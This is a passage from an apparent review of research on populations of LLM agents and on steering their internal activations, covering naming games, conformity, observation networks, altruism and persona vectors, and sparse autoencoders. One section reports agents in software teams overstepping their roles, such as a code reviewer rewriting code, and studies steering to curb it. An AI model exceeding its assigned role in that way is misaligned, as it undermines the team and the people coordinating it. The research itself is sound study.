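Here xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term subtracts agents with memory k when they have a new encounter, and the second adds agents who have memory k after an encounter. The probabilities come from the table. For example, when an agent with memory i meets one with memory j, it uses the first word and hears the second with probability qᵢ(1 − qⱼ). Physicists call this a mean-field theory, because each agent in effect meets the average of the population.

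### A worked example

A game in which agents remember only their last encounter shows how a group can acquire a preference that its members lack. In this example, whose numbers are invented, an agent with an empty memory chooses word A or word B with equal probability. After a match, it repeats its word. After a mismatch, it keeps A with probability 0.7 if it used A, and switches to A with probability 0.5 if it used B.

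Every mismatch involves one agent who used A and one who used B. Between them they used A once, but in their next encounters they will use it 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 times on average. Mismatches therefore help A. If Q is the probability that a randomly chosen agent uses A, the equation above reduces to

dQ/dt = (1.2 − 1) × Q(1 − Q) = 0.2Q(1 − Q)

The right-hand side is positive as long as both words are in use, so A spreads until every agent uses it. If every agent plays once per round, the share of A rises from 50% to about 55%, 60% and 65% in the first three rounds and to 89% after ten.

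Luck matters much more in a group of two. In the first round, the agents match on A a quarter of the time, on B a quarter of the time, and otherwise mismatch. After a mismatch, they both choose A with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and both choose B with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If they mismatch again, the same probabilities apply, so 70% of mismatches eventually end in A. The pair therefore settles on A with probability 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.6, compared with certainty for a very large group. Someone who tested an agent alone, with an empty memory, would find no preference.

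Researchers could also test the cause described in the example. If the 0.7 were 0.5, the two probabilities would add up to 1 and neither word would have an advantage. If it were 0.4, large groups would settle on B.

### How group size changes the outcome

Flint and colleagues tested 11 pairs of words on four models: GPT-4o, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen's QwQ-32B. All the agents in a group used the same model. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of them settled on "African" in 59.9% of runs with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with 100, and essentially all runs with 1,000.

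Groups could also reverse an individual preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and words. Large Llama populations never settled on either "less" or "more". According to the equation, both states of full agreement were unstable, so small departures from them grew.

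The paper calls these effects "collective misalignment", meaning only that the group's choice differs from what its members preferred at the start, not that the group acted against human values. The results still matter for safety testing, because a test with one agent or one group size could miss a bias that appears at another size.

### Simpler models of the group

The full table predicts the group, which is not very surprising, since the agents respond only to their prompts and the table covers every prompt they can receive. It is more useful to know how far researchers can simplify the table before the predictions fail.

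De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, reduced it to two numbers. Their agents had no memory, saw a list of everyone else's opinions and chose between two positions. Let m be the share of agents who hold the first position minus the share who hold the second. The probability that an agent chooses the first position is then roughly

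P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

where β measures how strongly agents follow the majority and h is their bias towards one position. (The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.) This curve fitted the choices well for almost all combinations of nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

The two numbers predict whether a group can get stuck on the position its members are biased against. This requires β to be greater than 1 and the size of the bias to be below a limit that depends on β. At β = 2 the limit is about 0.27, so a large enough majority for the disfavoured position can persist against a bias of 0.1 but not against one of 0.4.

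Groups of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, showed both outcomes. When they chose between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", they always moved to renewable energy, even when few agents supported it at first. When they chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", groups that started evenly divided settled on self-identification, but if 90% of the agents started with biological sex classification, almost all groups stayed there. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B moved towards self-identification from every starting point, so whether a group gets stuck depends on the model as well as the topic. Five wordings of the prompt gave curves of the same shape, but β and h varied enough that a group could get stuck under one wording and not under another.

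The list in these experiments included everyone. When agents see only their own contacts, the number of contacts matters too. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, agents running on the small model Mistral 7B decided whether to share one of four political posts after learning how many of their contacts had shared it. If 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, agents shared it at most 1% of the time. If 20 of 100 had, agents shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

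A model based only on the fraction of contacts who had shared a post does not distinguish between those two cases, and its predictions were poor. It usually overestimated how easily posts would spread, but for a post about gun rights on a sparse network, it failed to predict a cascade that grew from about 2% of agents to 73%. Predictions that used both the number of contacts and the number who had shared were close to the full simulations. Measuring the agents' responses took about two million queries per post.

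Evidence is mixed on how widely such simple models apply. *Physics of Agents* (2026) reports that a similar model from statistical physics accurately predicted collective behaviour on new questions and new kinds of network. However, *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a preregistered test, found no population that responded smoothly to changes in incentives and controls, although mean-field models of such populations typically assume a smooth response. A simple model that works for opinions may therefore fail when agents pursue rewards.

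### Changing who meets whom

Researchers can also use networks to change an interaction rule while keeping the agents the same. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) took the tables from the naming game and placed the simulated agents on different networks. They excluded two Llama word pairs that did not always reach agreement. In 40 of the 42 remaining combinations of model and word pair, the same word won most runs on every network.

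GPT-4o produced the two exceptions. For "she" and "he", all populations of 10,000 settled on "she" when any agent could meet any other. When each agent had only four fixed partners, 95% settled on "he". Since the table was the same in both cases, the network caused the reversal. The effect became stronger in larger populations, so it was not just luck.

Fixed partners also helped some populations to agree. Two Llama pairs failed to reach consensus when everyone could meet, but one of them did so on sparse networks. To find out why, the researchers reshuffled the connections before every encounter, which kept each agent's number of partners the same but prevented it from meeting the same ones repeatedly. They concluded that agreement depended on the similar memories that lasting neighbours build up.

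### Changing who observes whom

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) changed what agents could see but not whom their actions affected. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B played each of six games for 20 rounds. By default, each agent knew its own history and an anonymous summary of the group's last result. The experimenters added between 0 and 90 observation links, each of which showed one agent the past actions of another, so with 90 links every agent could see the past actions of all the others.

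In the public goods game, each agent could contribute up to 20 tokens per round. As in the earlier four-player example, contributors got back half of what they put in, but here each token contributed was worth five to the group. The table gives the group's total score in each game (higher is better), with later rounds counting for less.

| Game | Choice | No links | All 90 links |
|---|---|---|---|
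| **Discovery** | Safe reward or unknown option | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| **Sum-guessing** | A number; the group's sum must hit a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 |
| **Stag hunt** | Safe reward or a hunt that needs all ten agents | 2,082 | 2,408 |
| **Public goods** | Tokens to contribute | 9,299 | 5,514 |
| **Threshold public goods** | Tokens towards a project that pays only once funded | 3,628 | 2,793 |
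| **Crowded bar** | Stay home or visit a bar that is pleasant only below 70% attendance | 192 | 125 |

More observation helped in the discovery and sum-guessing games and hurt in the last three. The stag hunt showed no clear trend. The changes were not steady. In the threshold game, for example, the score fell, recovered almost completely with 70 links, and then dropped to its lowest point with 90.

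Ilami and Heydari attribute the pattern to imitation. Agents that observe one another copy what they see, so observation can help or hurt the group depending on which behaviour spreads. In the public goods game, low contributions spread. To test this explanation, they estimated how an agent's next change of action depended on the previous actions of the peers it observed and of those it did not. In five games, agents moved towards the actions of the peers they observed, and did so more than towards those of the others. All the agents were copies of one model, so they probably followed some peers more closely because they could see them.

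In the crowded bar, agents moved away from what their observed peers had done, which Ilami and Heydari interpret as sensible avoidance of a crowd. But they moved away much more strongly from the choices of unobserved peers (a coefficient of −0.46, compared with −0.10 for observed peers). Every agent saw the total attendance in the summary, so agents could avoid crowds without any links to peers. Seeing particular peers at the bar may have weakened that avoidance, which would help to explain why observation made the group worse off.

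The arrangement of links also mattered in the three games where observation hurt. Ilami and Heydari compared four networks with 40 links each. The worst was a "barbell" of two tight clusters joined by a narrow bridge, which scored 13–33% below the best network. They suggest that bad habits become entrenched within each cluster. The low score is surprising because in many models of human cooperation, clusters protect cooperators from defectors. But the four networks differed in several ways at once, so the experiment cannot show which feature caused it.

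The effects of observation may also come from the longer prompt. Each link adds a peer's past actions to the prompt, and this extra text may influence a small model whether or not it comes from the current group. A control could add the same amount of text about agents in an unrelated run. If contributions fell just as much, imitation among the group's members would not be needed to explain the decline.

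The results also come from one small model and depend on how it already behaves. Ilami and Heydari acknowledge that observation could in principle spread cooperation as readily as free-riding. The same links might raise the group's score in a population that starts by contributing generously. Anyone applying their advice to limit observation in games that reward free-riding to another model should test it there first.

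### When the agent can remain a black box

All these methods can identify causes at the level of the group without explaining how the model chooses. Passaro and colleagues know that the network reversed GPT-4o's convention, though nobody has explained why GPT-4o responds as it does to each memory. This may be enough explanation for someone who runs 1,000 copies of one model with one fixed prompt. That person can find the group size at which a convention becomes certain, or the majority at which an opinion becomes locked in, and test whether a new rule would prevent either outcome.

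This explanation carries over to another model only if the new model responds the same way, which it often does not. In the naming game, all four models had nearly identical initial tendencies for "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi-4 agents settled on "her" while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his". An engineer who replaced one model with another after checking only its first choice would miss this difference, because it comes from how the agents respond to later encounters. The equation would still be valid, but the engineer would have to measure the whole table again.

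The same applies to a new prompt or persona, and a mixed population needs a separate table for each model. Longer memories quickly increase the number of measurements needed, since a memory of six encounters has 5,461 possible states instead of 1,365. Agents that converse freely have far too many possible histories to list. Flint and colleagues found that the bias still grew with group size when agents added short justifications to their choices, but they could not test this version as thoroughly.

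These population models have not met the third condition of Pierucci and colleagues either. The naming-game, opinion and information-network studies all used artificial tasks and did not compare their predictions with the behaviour of deployed agents. Those agents may also receive information that the researchers left out of the prompt.

A table of responses also does not explain why the agent responds as it does. In the worked example, an agent that has just used A and heard B repeats A with probability 0.7. The agent might favour A, tend to repeat itself, or be influenced by where A appears in the prompt. Swapping the words or their order could help distinguish some of these explanations, but finding the computation that produces each response requires looking inside the model.

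## Finding role variables as directions inside a model

Suppose an agent gives away more money when its prompt describes a woman than when it describes a man. With an open-weight model, researchers can average the activations over many prompts about women, do the same for prompts about men, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, a list of numbers as long as the residual-stream vector. Researchers can then use this direction to steer the model in new runs. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) describes this kind of recipe, called contrastive activation addition, as the standard way to build a steering vector.

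Subtracting averages produces a direction for any variable, including one that has no effect on the model's decisions. Steering results are also easy to over-interpret.

### From a role variable to an injection

Ma (2025), in *Steering Prosocial AI Agents*, applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B in a dictator game in which both players start with $20. The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Sociological Methodology* in February 2026 as *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*. Each prompt specified the dictator's gender, the dictator's age (between 20 and 60), whether the dictator would meet the recipient afterwards, and whether the dictator could take money as well as give it. Ma drew all four variables at random for each trial.

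The method starts with a mean difference. If h is the residual-stream vector at some layer, the gender direction at that layer is

g = mean h (female prompts) − mean h (male prompts)

Because the other variables are random, the two groups have about the same mix of ages and framings, so these largely cancel out.

Ma then removes the overlap with the other variables. With a as the age direction, the part of the gender direction that does not overlap with age is

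g′ = g − [(g · a) / (a · a)] a

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of two vectors and adding up the results. To see what the formula does, imagine vectors with two entries instead of 4,096, with g = (3, 1) and a = (0, 2). Then g · a = 2 and a · a = 4, so the formula subtracts half of a and leaves g′ = (3, 0). This "partial" vector is perpendicular to the age direction. (Ma removes the overlap with all three other variables, not only age.)

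Next comes a direction for the decision itself, d. It is the average activation when the agent gave $10 minus the average when it gave nothing. Ma projects the partial vector onto d, which keeps only the part that points along the decision:

p = [(g′ · d) / (d · d)] d

If d = (1, 1), then g′ · d = 3 and d · d = 2, so p = (1.5, 1.5). Finally, Ma adds a multiple of this projection to the residual stream while the model runs:

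h̃ = h + αp

The number α sets the strength and sign of the injection. In the example, α = 2 adds (3, 3) and α = −2 subtracts it. Ma expects a positive α to amplify the influence of gender on the decision and a negative α to reduce it.

Removing the overlap with age can also remove part of the effect of the word "female" in a prompt. The experiment assigns ages at random, so an overlap that persists over many trials comes mostly from the model, which may represent women as younger than men. A researcher who wants to measure the word's total effect should leave the overlap in.

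### Why the framing dominated

Ma first ran 1,000 trials without any injection. Only 571 passed a check that the answer followed the game's rules and had correct arithmetic, and the regressions excluded trials that failed.

Ma compared each variable's direction with the decision direction using cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, and the dot product, which also depends on their lengths. Gender had a moderate cosine similarity with the decision direction but a tiny dot product. In the two-number example, (3, 0) and (0.03, 0) make the same angle with the decision direction, but the second has a dot product one hundredth as large. By the dot product, the framing of the game (giving only, or taking allowed) mattered far more than any other variable, even after Ma removed its overlap with the others. Framing also had a strong effect in the regressions on the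 agents' choices.

However, the internal measure may exaggerate the effect of framing. Ma randomised the framing but could not randomise the decision, so trials with a $10 gift and trials with no gift may contain different mixes of framings. Suppose 80% of the $10 trials and 40% of the no-gift trials had the giving-only prompt. The decision direction would then contain 0.4 times the framing direction, and the two would align even if the model ignored the framing when choosing an amount. Calculating the decision direction separately within each framing would remove this problem.

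### What happened when Ma steered "gender"

Ma intervened at 31 of the model's 32 layers, one layer at a time, with 61 injection strengths from −30 to 30, for a total of 1,891 interventions with 1,000 trials each. For each intervention, Ma used logistic regression to estimate how a female persona changed the odds that any money moved between the players.

The gender coefficient was statistically significant in 320 of the 1,891 cases (17%), and positive in 315 of those. It was often positive even when the injection was negative and should have lowered it. Across all interventions, the correlation between injection strength and the gender coefficient was between -0.05 and 0.05.

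Ma considers the 320 significant results a substantial proportion and consistent with the theory, but acknowledges that they form no clear pattern and that the theory predicts a much stronger correlation. Ma attributes this to the model's representations interacting in complex ways that the method does not fully capture.

A simpler explanation is that the injections hardly changed the effect of gender. For one intervention, Ma gives a coefficient of 0.16 with a p-value of 0.34, which implies a standard error of about 0.17. Suppose the true coefficient was 0.17 in every run, whatever Ma injected. With that standard error, about 320 of the 1,891 estimates would be significantly positive by chance, and about three would be significantly negative. The actual numbers were 315 and five.

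The number of trials that passed the logic check also fits this explanation. It averaged 615 per intervention, with a standard deviation of 15.3. If every trial had the same 61.5% chance of passing, the standard deviation would be √(1,000 × 0.615 × 0.385), or 15.4. On both measures, the 1,891 interventions look much like 1,891 repeats of one experiment. A few combinations of layer and strength may still have had a real effect, but Ma would need to rerun them to find out.

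The average of 615 is higher than the 571 in the baseline run, but the baseline may have been an unusual run. Ma suggests that the injection nudged the model towards clearer decisions and cleaner arithmetic. However, the 61 strengths include zero, so 31 of the interventions injected nothing, and the rest were split evenly between pushing towards giving and pushing away from it. It is hard to see why all of these would improve arithmetic equally. Comparing the 31 zero-strength runs with the others would be a better test than comparing everything with that one baseline.

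### Different variables, same vector

The formulas may explain why steering "gender" did not behave as Ma expected. The calculation ends with a projection onto the decision direction d, so its result is always a multiple of d, whichever variable it starts from. The table continues the example, treating age in the same way as gender.

| | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|
| **Mean difference** | (3, 1) | (0, 2) |
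| **After removing the other variable** | (3, 0) | (−0.6, 1.8) |
| **Projection onto the decision (1, 1)** | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.6, 0.6) |

Injecting gender at α = 2 and injecting age at α = 5 both add (3, 3) to the residual stream, so the two injections have the same effect on the model. At any given layer, the choice of variable affects only the size and sign of the injection's push along the decision direction.

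Ma states that the manipulation "remains specific to" the chosen variable because it uses the partial vector. That holds for the partial vector but not for its projection. In the example, the partial vector (3, 0) is perpendicular to age, but its projection (1.5, 1.5) has a dot product of 3 with the age direction. The projection therefore overlaps with age more than the original gender direction did, which had a dot product of 2.

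A second problem is that Ma adds the same vector to the activations of male and female agents. By Ma's approximation, a small injection shifts the decision by α times a constant, which should make both groups more generous or both less so. The gender coefficient measures the gap between the groups, so an equal shift doesn't change it. The coefficient can change only if one group reacts more strongly than the other to the same injection. A near-zero correlation between α and the coefficient is therefore roughly what the method should produce.

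Ma chose the projection because injecting the whole partial vector might also alter the agent's style or the way it justifies its choice. But (3, 0) would at least be an intervention on gender. To change how much gender matters, Ma could have stretched or shrunk each agent's position along that direction, measured from the midpoint between the male and female averages. This would move male and female agents in opposite directions, widening or narrowing the gap between them.

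Ma also checked specificity directly and reports that in 284 of the 320 significant cases (89%), the coefficients of the other variables did not change significantly. But this percentage would be high even if the injections did nothing, because the criterion for an effect was much stricter for the other variables than for gender. Gender counted as successfully manipulated if its coefficient differed from zero, which a small constant gender effect would often achieve with no injection. Another variable counted as affected only if its 95% confidence interval did not overlap with the one from the baseline run.

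The exception was the variable for meeting the recipient, whose coefficient changed more often. Ma connects this to studies in which women's generosity depends more than men's on social distance, but that explanation is doubtful because the injected vector contains nothing specific to gender. An unusual estimate in the baseline run would also produce many apparent changes, because every intervention was compared with that run.

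The study addresses what Ma calls internal validity, meaning the model's own representations, and leaves external validity to later comparisons with people. Its mean differences are a sound way to show how average activations change with gender, age and framing, but the study lacks evidence that the gender direction has its own causal effect on giving. For later simulations, Ma advises trying many injections and keeping those whose results come closest to human data. If the estimates vary mostly by chance, the best match will often be a lucky one, and a "gender effect" of 0.66 selected this way would probably shrink in a repeat run.

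### An altruism direction in six games

Researchers can avoid the shared-vector problem by adding the trait direction itself. Sun and Zhang (2026) did this in *Persona Vectors in Games* with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with 28 layers. They also derived the direction from material unrelated to the games, so a change in play would show that the direction's effect carries over to them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as charitable giving and helping co-workers. Sun and Zhang paired each dilemma with five instructions to favour others and five to favour oneself, and collected responses. GPT-4.1-mini rated the altruism of each response from 0 to 100. Sun and Zhang kept the pairs in which the altruistic response scored at least 50 and the other scored less. They then averaged the activations over all the words of each response and took the mean difference between the two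 kinds of response at layer 20.

They added this direction, multiplied by a number between −5 and 5, while Qwen played six games. Four were the dictator game, the trust game, the ultimatum game and the prisoner's dilemma. In the fifth, two agents fished from a lake whose stock collapsed if they took too much. In the sixth, the agent decided how much to pay someone it had caused to lose $100.

The dictator gave away an average of $15 out of $100 without steering and $55 with the altruism direction added at a strength of 3. Offers in the ultimatum game and payments in the apology game also rose. The agent's explanations changed as well. In the dictator game, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per response at a strength of −3 and almost never at 3, while "kind" never appeared at −3 and appeared 1.1 times per response at 3.

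Steering away from altruism was much less effective. The agent became slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2, but stronger negative steering made it offer more money in the dictator and ultimatum games. The weak effect may be partly because the unsteered agent gave only $15 as dictator, which left little room for a decrease. Qwen's unsteered answers were also about as selfish, in both ratings and activations, as its answers when instructed to be selfish. Neither fact explains why strong negative steering raised the offers. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one line in activation space. Their strongest injections also made responses less coherent, so some of the larger offers may no longer follow from the model's reasoning. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a vector, built with a sparse autoencoder,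 that moved giving in both directions, so the asymmetry is not universal.

### Forgiving words and less forgiving choices

Sun and Zhang built a forgiveness direction in the same way and tried it in eight situations, in most of which another agent had behaved badly. As the direction's strength increased, GPT-4.1-mini rated the responses as more forgiving in all eight, but the choices became less forgiving in several.

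In the trust game, for example, the other agent had previously kept everything. The unsteered model tended to express sympathy for the other agent's difficulties and consider the possible profit from investing again. The strongly steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent a cautious sum of around $30. The amount sent in a trust game also reflects appetite for risk, so this result alone may not show that the model became less forgiving. However, the agent's choices also became less forgiving in a game where it could pay $5 to make a partner who had taken too much lose $15, and appetite for risk is a less convincing explanation there.

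How Sun and Zhang made the direction may help explain this. They averaged over every word of written answers about forgiveness, which a language model had screened for sounding forgiving. That average should capture forgiving prose very well, but nothing links it to amounts of money. The altruism direction had a milder form of the same problem. In the apology game, raising its strength from 0 to 5 tripled the ratings of altruism but increased the payment by only half. Using the same model to select the training answers and judge the results makes it easy to mistake a change of tone for a change of conduct, so the amounts of money are better evidence than the ratings.

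Sun and Zhang also asked whether a model represents its own altruism separately from the altruism it expects of others. They built an expectations direction from instructions to be optimistic or pessimistic about other people's generosity, and rewrote the games so that Qwen predicted what the other player would do. These predictions changed more with the expectations direction than with the original altruism direction. They concluded that the two are partly distinct.

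That is plausible, but the comparison is incomplete. Establishing the separation also requires showing that the original direction has the larger effect on the agent's own giving. The two vectors may also differ in length, and a longer vector changes the model's activations more at the same strength setting. If the separation is confirmed, it would help explain cooperation. An agent may contribute to a common pot because it is generous or only because it expects the others to contribute, and researchers could change one of these without changing the other.

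### Would another direction have done the same?

If steering a model toward "altruism" makes it give more, the direction may still not represent altruism. The steering might have worked because the added vector was large, or because many directions change the model's behaviour. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested steering vectors for simple word tasks. These vectors had to be much larger than the natural changes in activations. In a Llama model, the effect was specific to the intended task's vector, which scored 0.82 on a normalised scale, while four comparison vectors of the same length scored between −0.32 and 0.09. The effect was not specific in a Qwen model, where the intended vector scored 0.54 and three comparison vectors scored 0.61 to 0.67.

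The usual control is a random vector of equal length. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) show in *SteerCheck* that this test is easy to pass. They studied a mean-difference direction that makes Qwen3-14B less inclined to flatter the user, and scaled every vector to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. None of 320 random directions matched the average effect of the mean-difference direction. However, random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly perpendicular to almost any other vector. With 4,096 entries, the cosine between two of them is typically around 1/64. A larger effect than theirs therefore shows that the direction matters, but not that the intended concept is responsible.

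A tougher control keeps the same pairs of examples but randomly flips which member of each pair counts as positive. Four of 320 vectors made this way had a larger effect than the real direction, which therefore failed the test that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. But those four pointed in nearly the same direction as the real one, with cosines above 0.80, and a quarter of all the flipped vectors had cosines above 0.5. Failing this control is weak evidence that the real direction was unspecific, because the control partly compared it with near copies of itself.

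*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found that mean-difference vectors clearly beat vectors from shuffled labels, whose average effect was close to zero. A shuffled vector is as likely to point against the original vector as along it, so the average may be near zero because opposite effects cancel out, even if some of them are large.

Even if a steering vector passed every control, that would not show that it is the only direction that produces the behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) added random perpendicular vectors to directions for formality, politeness and sentiment, and the steered behaviour barely changed. Many different vectors can therefore produce the same behaviour, so an altruism vector that raises gifts to $55 may not be the one the model computes when it acts generously without steering.

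A vector that works on average can also shift behaviour the wrong way on some inputs. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* cites a 2024 finding that a mean-difference vector did this on 30–50% of inputs. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, at least seven of 128 test items moved the wrong way even though the average effect was strong. This matters more for simulating many different people than for setting a chatbot's general tone. An altruism vector might make agents more generous on average but some personas less so, giving the simulated population the wrong distribution of generosity.

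### When the label fits more than one process

Researchers can also train a probe and use its weights as the steering direction, instead of subtracting averages. Fan and colleagues did this in Llama-3.3-70B for a choice between a guaranteed 50 tokens (a currency here, not text) and an even chance of winning a larger or smaller sum. Someone indifferent to risk would switch to the gamble once the larger sum passed 100. The unsteered agents switched at about 125. By adjusting the steering strength, they could move the switching point to almost any target between 30 and 200, with an average error of about two tokens.

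This is impressive control, but it is less certain that the direction represents risk-taking. The probe was trained on trials with different prizes, each labelled by whether the agent chose the gamble. Agents gamble more often when the prize is large, so the probe could have separated the two groups of trials by detecting the size of the prize. Pushing the activations along such a direction might make the model act as if the prize were bigger, which would also lower the switching point. Training on trials with the same prize, using personas that differ in their attitude to risk, would distinguish between the two explanations.

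The altruism direction has a similar difficulty. It comes from an ultimatum game in which the agent responds to offers and acceptance counts as high altruism. But a purely selfish responder also accepts any positive offer, since refusing leaves it with nothing. Steering that makes the agent accept $10 out of $100 might make it care more about the proposer or more about money. A dictator game could distinguish these motives because they lead to opposite choices there.

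Prompts can sometimes control behaviour about as well as steering does. In the ultimatum game, changing the share of worked examples that ended in acceptance moved the acceptance threshold gradually between about 10 and 40 tokens. In the lottery, worked examples with reasoning did not help, and the switching point stayed close to 100 however many of them ended in a gamble. Telling the agent to be "barely risky" had no effect, while "slightly risky" made it gamble for tiny prizes. Fan and colleagues conclude that the advantage of steering is clearest for risk and much smaller for altruism.

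### Traits that move together

Steering a model along a direction for one trait may also change other traits, even when the direction is well labelled. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) measured the cosines between directions for the Big Five personality traits. Extraversion and openness had a cosine of 0.68, so moving the model's activations one unit towards extraversion also moves them 0.68 units towards openness. Agreeableness and neuroticism had a cosine of −0.55, so moving towards one moves partly away from the other. Forcing all five directions to be perpendicular made steering much less effective.

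*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) got better results from making directions perpendicular when steering several traits at once, though some interference remained. Warmth and sycophancy were especially hard to separate, partly because some training examples for one also showed the other. The conflicting results suggest that whether overlap between directions is a problem depends on the traits. Some of the overlap may come from careless examples, and some may be part of how the model represents a warm person. Subtracting the second kind leaves a direction that seldom occurs in the model's activations on ordinary text.

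The results also depend on which layers researchers examine. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike et al., 2025) compared activations for statements typical of 14 political, ethical and personality types in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Large differences appeared only in the final third of the layers. In the last layer of the Llama model, the activations characteristic of different ethical views overlapped more than those of different political views, so liberalism and conservatism were easier to tell apart than, for example, utilitarianism and moral nihilism.

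The layers with the clearest differences may not be the best ones to alter. Sun and Zhang steered at layer 20 of 28, and Fan and colleagues used layer 48 of 80. By the last layers, the model has done most of the computation that leads to its choice, so a direction there may reflect what it is about to write. Cintas and colleagues did not alter any activations, so their results show where persona information is easy to find but don't establish where the model uses it.

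### Role directions in teams of agents

Most of this research steers a single agent that makes one decision. *Mind Your Own Role* (Yang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) used steering on software teams, in which agents play a chief executive, a code reviewer and so on, and pass work from one to the next. Agents often did one another's jobs, as when a code reviewer rewrote a program it was supposed to comment on. This happened at least once in 43% of tasks with Qwen2.5-7B in a system called ChatDev.

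Yang and colleagues built a direction for each role by processing the same task with and without the role's instructions. The mean difference is

v = mean [h (task and role instructions) − h (task alone)]

They also trained a probe to estimate from the activations the probability q that the agent was overstepping its role. At every token, they replaced h with

h̃ = h + αqv

For Qwen, α was 1.2, so an agent that was certainly overstepping received a push 1.2 times as large as the average shift caused by the role instructions, while an agent that kept to its role received almost none. This push is much smaller than adding many times a natural difference. In one example, the estimated probability of overstepping started to rise before the reviewer had written any code, so the correction could begin before the mistake.

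The table shows the results for ChatDev with Qwen. GPT-4o judged whether agents had overstepped, and it agreed with human annotators on at least 96% of a sample for each role. Quality combines measures of whether the program is complete, runs, and fits the request.

| Method | Tasks with overstepping | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| **Role instructions only** | 42.7% | 0.755 |
| **Good and bad examples in the prompt** | 25.9% | 0.813 |
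| **Judge each response and redo bad ones** | 15.3% | 0.811 |
| **Fine-tune the model for each role** | 11.5% | 0.830 |
| **Constant steering** | 5.9% | 0.821 |
| **Steering scaled by the probe** | 7.8% | 0.838 |

Constant steering prevented the most overstepping, but it occasionally made agents that had been doing their jobs properly produce meaningless text. Scaling the steering by the probe's estimate avoided this but prevented slightly less overstepping. Adding two examples to the prompt achieved about 70% of the improvement in quality, but between 37% and 52% in the three other combinations of system and model that Yang and colleagues tested.

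With the scaled steering, teams also finished their tasks 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast, presumably because agents no longer duplicated work or confused the agents that came after them. The workflow and the written role instructions stayed the same, so the altered activations must have caused the teams' improvement.

It is less clear that the direction represents a particular role. It contains everything that changes when instructions are added to a prompt, which may include a general tendency to follow instructions more closely. Giving the code reviewer the chief executive's direction would help to settle this. If overstepping fell as much as it does with the reviewer's own direction, the effect would not depend on the role. Adding a direction also shows only that more of it makes agents keep to their roles. Subtracting the reviewer's own direction while leaving its instructions in the prompt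 would test whether the model normally relies on that direction to follow them.

Results from software teams may also not carry over to agents with detailed personas. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that explicit personality descriptions in a prompt consistently overrode steering. Yang and colleagues steered their agents in the same direction as the prompt. Steering a simulated prison guard along a direction labelled "respectful" would be harder if its prompt described it as abusive, because that description would stay in the prompt.

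## Breaking generosity into smaller internal features

An "altruism" direction can combine everything that differs between generous and selfish text, such as ideas about fairness, a warmer tone or larger sums of money. If a model gives more after researchers add the direction to its activations, they can't tell which part was responsible. Sparse autoencoders can divide activations into smaller pieces, called features, which researchers can label and change separately.

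### How a sparse autoencoder works

The method assumes that a model represents many more concepts than its activation vector has entries. This is possible if each concept has its own direction and only a few are in use at once. Because these directions have to overlap, a single entry usually doesn't correspond to one concept. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) set out this assumption and test how well the method recovers such directions.

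An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its own input, in this case the activation vector h from one layer. An encoder turns h into a much longer list of numbers, z₁ to zₘ, one for each feature. None of them can be negative, and a feature is active when its number is above zero. A decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its number:

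ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and b is a constant vector. Training adjusts both halves of the network to make this quantity small, on average, over a large collection of activations:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term penalizes activity, which pushes most of the numbers to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

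Suppose h is (3, 4), b is zero, and the decoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The network can rebuild h from the first two directions, with activities of 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with an activity of 5. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. If vectors like (3, 4) occur mainly in text about sharing, researchers can then find a "sharing" feature that they would have missed by looking at either entry of h alone.

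TopK autoencoders directly limit how many features are active. As *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) describes them, they keep only the k largest feature values and set the rest to zero. THU-KEG's *OpenSAE* (2025) is a public collection of TopK autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B. Each one turns a vector of 4,096 numbers into 262,144 possible features, and its developers trained them on 22 billion tokens of text.

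### Where the labels come from

Training produces numbered features without names. To name one, researchers usually show a language model the passages on which the feature was most active and ask for a short description. Korznikov and colleagues then gave a second copy of the model the description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the feature, and asked it to predict which ones did. Its predictions were 90% accurate on average.

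They also trained an autoencoder whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. Its labels scored 88%. A good label therefore shows that a feature responds to a recognisable pattern in text, but is weak evidence that the model uses that feature.

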